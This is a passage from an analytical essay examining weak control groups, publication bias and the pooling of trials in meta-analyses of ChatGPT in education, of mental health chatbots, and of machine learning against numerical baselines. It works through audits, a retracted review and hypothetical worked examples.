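The researchers attribute the remaining 17.9 points to deeper reflection, but a simpler explanation may be mainly that people who answered first consulted a reliable source more often. "ChatGPT" here was a set of three ready-made prompts per puzzle, with prepared answers that were always correct. The 39 people who answered first opened 52 of these answers in total, while the 41 with direct help opened 26. Those who answered first also saw each puzzle twice and could change their answer. Showing the prepared answers to everyone in both groups that had help would remove the difference in consultation, and letting the group without help answer twice would measure the effect of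 a second attempt.

Removing participants may also have affected the result. Hussein Keke and colleagues recruited 150 people and removed 20, mostly because what they said about using ChatGPT didn't match the records. This left 50 people without help, 41 with direct help and 39 who answered first. If each group started with 50, everyone removed came from the two ChatGPT groups. If they would have scored 33%, like the group without help, the advantage of answering first over direct help would fall from 18 points to about 13.

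Because the advice was always right, any procedure that got people to read more of it was likely to raise their scores. In the trial by Tao and colleagues, where half the advice was wrong, students who accepted more of it would have produced worse proposals. A fair test of answering first would mix right and wrong advice and report how often people followed each kind.

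## Reviews that pool many trials

Many of the trials described so far were too small to give precise answers. A *meta-analysis* pools the results of many trials into one average. Because the trials use different tests, researchers first convert each result into an *effect size*, often Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (mean of the AI group − mean of the control group) ÷ standard deviation

Here *J* is a correction for small samples, slightly below 1. If exam marks have a standard deviation of 20 points and the AI group scores 14 points higher, *g* is about 0.7. If the marks follow a bell curve, the average student in the AI group would outscore about 76% of the control group.

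Pooling reduces random error, but it can't remove a fault that most of the trials share. Suppose an AI tutor has an advantage of 0.1 over a control that gives equally good feedback. If 80 of 100 trials give the control group no feedback, and this adds 0.6 to the tutor's advantage in those trials, the pooled effect is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.58. Another 100 trials of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval around 0.58, so the result would look more certain but be no closer to 0.1.

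### Large pooled effects in education

The pooled effects for ChatGPT and similar tools are often large. Doo and Park (2026), in *A Meta-Analysis of ChatGPT’s Influence on Learning Achievement*, report a *g* of 0.57, and Cecilia Zhang, in *Transforming Learning or Empty Promise*, reports 1.19. In two well-known reviews from 2025, Deng and colleagues report 0.70 from 62 studies, and Wang and Fan report 0.87 from 51. Taken at face value, these last two effects would mean that ChatGPT is more effective than tutoring software designed for teaching, according to Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) in *Color Me Confounded*.

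Wang and Fan's review shares 31 of its 51 articles with the review by Deng and colleagues, so the reviews are not independent confirmations of each other. Some of the pooled results also lack a control group. In Doo and Park's review, 18 of the 86 effects come from studies that tested one group before and after it used ChatGPT, so those effects include whatever the students would have learned anyway.

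Reviews with narrower questions report smaller effects. Strohmaier, Bödefeld and Reinhold (2026) pooled 15 studies of generative AI in mathematics and found an effect of 0.31. Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback*, pooled 41 studies with 4,813 students and found an effect of 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.60. Feedback from a person is a stronger control than no feedback, so we would expect a smaller effect if weak controls inflate results. But the reviews cover different subjects and outcomes, and the confidence interval in the feedback review includes Doo and Park's 0.57.

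### Checking the controls one by one

The main objection to these averages is one Richard Clark raised about earlier technologies in 1983. He argued that a teaching medium doesn't cause learning by itself, and that the gains in *media comparison* studies, which compare a new technology with older forms of teaching, often come from differences in teaching method. If one class gets instant comments from ChatGPT and another gets no comments, the trial tests comments as much as ChatGPT. Robert Kozma replied in 1991 that each medium has distinct capabilities, which can affect learning when teachers combine them with suitable methods. ChatGPT, for example, can comment on 30 drafts at once, which few teachers could do. Kozma's reply is a good reason to study what only a chatbot can do, but the control group in such a study still has to get everything else the chatbot group gets.

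Weidlich, Gasevic and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in Education*, applied Clark's argument to the review by Deng and colleagues. They set three minimum requirements for an interpretable study: a precise description of what the ChatGPT group did, an equally precise description of what the control group did, and an outcome that validly measures learning. When they audited some of the pooled experiments, only a small minority met all three. They concluded that the pooled effect could be too high or too low.

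Lawson and colleagues, who include Weidlich, then checked each study pooled in the two 2025 reviews. Two people independently coded each comparison between a ChatGPT group and a control group. They asked whether the groups had the same general teaching methods, the same amount of practice with the kind of task in the final test, and the same time to learn.

| | Deng and colleagues (63 comparisons) | Wang and Fan (46 comparisons) |
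|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT condition described fully enough to repeat | 32 | 25 |
| Control condition described fully enough to repeat | 24 | 21 |
| No mismatch on any of the three features | 6 | 3 |
| Clear mismatch on at least one feature | 20 | 17 |
| No clear mismatch, but information missing | 37 | 26 |

The standard for matching was lenient. If ChatGPT gave students feedback, for instance, any form of feedback in the control group counted as a match. The coders also dropped a question about whether the two groups had studied the same content, because they found it too hard to judge. Even so, they could confirm that the conditions matched in only 10% of the comparisons from the first review and 7% from the second. Where the teaching methods clearly differed, the difference favoured the ChatGPT group in 18 of 19 cases in the first review and 16 of 17 in the second.

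Some of the outcome measures were unfair too. In seven comparisons from the first review and eight from the second, students in the ChatGPT group could use it during the final test. In one such study, these students translated a text with ChatGPT while the control group translated it by hand.

Among the comparisons in the first review that measured learning directly, ChatGPT won 27. Lawson and colleagues judged the two conditions comparable in one of these, not comparable in 11 and impossible to judge in 15. For the second review, the figures were 2, 6 and 10. (The two counts of comparable wins can't both be exact, since every fully matched comparison in the second review is also in the first, but the number is tiny either way.)

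The audit doesn't prove that weak controls produced the large averages. In the first review, the conditions clearly differed in 11 of the 27 wins and two of the nine ties. We would expect this pattern if mismatches help ChatGPT win, but nine ties are too few to establish it, and most of them lacked the information needed to judge. The audit does show that the published studies can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of the teaching that came with it. Lawson and colleagues accept that researchers may compare whole packages if they credit any improvement to the package.

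Both reviews also included only trials whose control group did not use ChatGPT, so even a perfectly matched trial from either review can't show whether a structured tutor is better than a default chat model.

### The retracted review

Springer Nature retracted Wang and Fan's review on 22 April 2026, after it had spread widely on social media and been cited hundreds of times, according to *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, an NEPC blog post by the education researcher Ben Williamson. Lawson and colleagues report that the retraction followed an editor's concerns about discrepancies that reduced confidence in the analyses, results and conclusions.

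The retraction suggests that pooling can go wrong, but it isn't evidence about weak controls, because the stated reason doesn't mention them. Lawson and colleagues looked at the 20 articles in Wang and Fan's review that were not in the other review. One duplicated another article in the review, one had been retracted, one didn't compare a treatment group with a control group, and one was a meta-analysis. Lawson and colleagues don't say whether these were the discrepancies that worried the editor.

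Before the retraction, critics had also pointed to publication bias. Studies with positive results are more likely to be published, so an average of published studies tends to be too high. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* reanalysed Wang and Fan's data and concluded that correcting for this bias greatly reduces the effects.

The same problem seems to affect research on AI and learning in general. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, František Bartoš and colleagues collected 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses. After adjusting for publication bias, they estimated an average effect of 0.20 (95% credible interval 0.00 to 0.32), about a third of the unadjusted figure. The effects also varied so much that the prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably lie, runs from −1.5 to 1.9.

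The remaining 0.20 is not the effect of AI against a fair control. Statistical corrections for publication bias estimate which results are missing from the literature, but they don't adjust for control groups that received no feedback. If weak controls inflated the individual results, they inflate the adjusted average as well. The corrections also depend on assumptions about how researchers and journals select results, and they are less reliable when effects vary as much as they do here, so the 0.20 could be too low or too high.

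### Chatbots for depression and anxiety

Reviews of mental health chatbots are more useful for studying controls because several report separate effects for different kinds of control. In the results below, a positive number means the chatbot group improved more.

*Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026) covers 39 trials, the most of any review. Chatbots reduced symptoms of depression by 0.31 (0.17 to 0.46) and anxiety by 0.28 (0.05 to 0.51) compared with all controls combined. The effect did not differ significantly between the three groups of controls: waiting lists or assessment only, information or attention, and other active treatments.

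Three other reviews give figures for each type of control. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) pooled 29 trials of chatbots that use techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. In *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (2025), Du, Ren and colleagues, most of whom worked for a technology company, reported separate results for chatbots that follow fixed rules. The third review is *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*.

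| Review | Control | Effect on depression (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Passive, such as a waiting list (12 trials) | 0.49 (0.29 to 0.69) |
| Gong and colleagues | Active (15 trials) | 0.60 (0.35 to 0.85) |
| Du and colleagues | No treatment | 0.29 (0.01 to 0.57) |
| Du and colleagues | Self-help books or reading | 0.24 (−0.98 to 1.45) |
| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* | Waiting list (3 trials) | 0.19 (0.05 to 0.33) |
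| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* | Books (5 trials) | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.76) |

If weak controls inflated these results, effects should be larger against passive controls than against active ones. In two of the three reviews they are smaller. Gong and colleagues tested the difference and found that it could easily be chance (p = 0.46). For the last review, a rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that the gap between books and waiting lists is too large to be chance alone (p of about 0.01), but the effect is larger against books. Taken literally, that would mean that giving someone a self-help book is worse than giving them nothing, which few people would conclude.

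Du and colleagues describe their chatbots as significantly better than no treatment but not significantly different from books. The two estimates are almost the same, so the difference in significance gives no reason to think that books are a stronger control.

Two further reviews point in the expected direction. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 trials. Effects were 0.20 larger with passive controls than with active ones, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.45), and its confidence interval would run from roughly −0.45 to 0.85. The difference shrank to 0.07 when the analysis also accounted for the chatbot's purpose and whether a person helped participants use it.

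*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, which covers adolescents and young adults, is the only one of these reviews to report a significant difference between types of control. Across 21 trials, chatbots reduced distress by 0.35 overall. The effect against active controls was not significant, and was smaller than against information or passive controls (p = 0.02). This supports the idea that weak controls inflate results, but control type was one of seven characteristics tested, and testing several can produce a low p-value by chance. The review reports the difference for distress overall, but not for depression or anxiety separately.

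The controls called "active" in these reviews vary widely. Gong and colleagues count ordinary care as active, along with sham treatments and alternative therapies. For someone on a long waiting list, ordinary care may amount to very little. An average over such different controls is little help in judging how chatbots compare with a good alternative.

These reviews largely lack the most relevant control, another chatbot. Zhang and colleagues excluded trials in which the control had chatbot features, including one in which every control group used a chatbot. Du and colleagues sorted controls into human care, books and no treatment, with no category for another chatbot. Most of the chatbots in these reviews also work differently from today's chat models. In Sohn and colleagues' review, 31 of the 39 trials used systems that select replies from a prepared set. The reviews therefore can't show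 how a therapy protocol would compare with a default chat model.

### Why comparing control types can mislead

Random assignment protects comparisons within a trial, but it doesn't protect a meta-analysis's comparisons between trials with strong and weak controls, because researchers choose the controls. Those who choose a demanding control may also recruit more people, measure more carefully or study sicker patients. Sohn and colleagues make this point about their own comparisons, which they describe as observational.

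Differences between participants could easily hide the effect of a control. Sohn and colleagues found an effect on depression of 0.64 in people with a clinical condition and 0.07 in people without notable symptoms. Suppose that every active control lowers a chatbot's lead by 0.2 compared with a waiting list. Suppose also that 20% of the waiting-list trials study clinical patients, compared with 70% of the trials with active controls, and that all the others study people without symptoms. The average effects would be:

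- waiting list: 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.07 = 0.18
- active control: 0.7 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.07 − 0.2 = 0.27

The active controls appear easier to beat, even though each one reduced the chatbot's lead. A mixture like this could explain the odd result for books and waiting lists. Reviewers can adjust for participants' symptoms, but not for much else with 15 or fewer trials per group.

Publication bias can also hide the difference between results with weak and strong controls, while making the pooled effect larger. Suppose researchers run 100 trials with a weak control, where the true effect is 0.5, and 100 with a strong control, where it is 0.1. Each trial has 50 people per group, and journals publish only significant results in the chatbot's favour. They would publish about 71 of the trials with weak controls, but only about 7 of those with strong controls.

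| | Weak control | Strong control | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Trials run | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Trials published | 71 | 7 | 78 |
| Average published effect | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.59 |

The pooled effect is almost twice the true average, partly because more than 90% of the published trials have weak controls. The few trials with strong controls that are published happened to get large results, so the published gap between the two kinds of control is 0.12 instead of the true 0.40. Real journals are less strict than this, but they probably bias reviews in the same direction. The control may therefore matter a great deal even when a review finds no difference between control types.

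It is hard to say how much this happens in the mental health trials. Sohn and colleagues found signs of publication bias for depression but not for anxiety. Gong and colleagues found none. Zhang and colleagues estimated that clearly positive results were about 3.5 times as likely to appear as others, yet their correction raised the pooled effect from 0.41 to 0.54, whereas correcting for missing negative results would normally lower it. There are too few trials for any of these checks to be very informative.

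Trials with several arms avoid most of these problems, because the same researchers randomly assign similar people to each control. Meta-analyses can lose this information. Five of the 29 trials in the review by Gong and colleagues had more than two arms, and when several groups in a trial met the criteria, the reviewers combined them into one. This is standard advice and avoids counting participants twice. But if a trial has both a waiting list and a self-help book, merging the two removes the only randomised comparison between them. Reviewers who want to know how much controls matter should pool the within-trial differences between controls before comparing separate trials.

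### Counting weak baselines in machine learning

Machine learning has a similar problem. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim examined 76 articles on fluid flow that reported beating a standard numerical method, and found that 60 of them (79%) used a weak baseline.

The review had two main rules for a fair comparison. The new method and the standard one should be equally accurate or take equal time, and the standard method should be efficient for the problem. An article breaks the first rule if it compares a fast, rough answer from a neural network with a slow, very precise answer from a conventional program. The conventional program may be just as fast when it is set to give an equally rough answer.

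This count is firmer than the one in education, where missing information left more than half of the comparisons undecided. But it comes from one technical field and predates most current work on language models. It also measures only how common weak baselines are, not how much each one inflated the result. Measuring that requires rerunning the comparison with a stronger baseline, as Ferreira and colleagues did for multi-agent debate.
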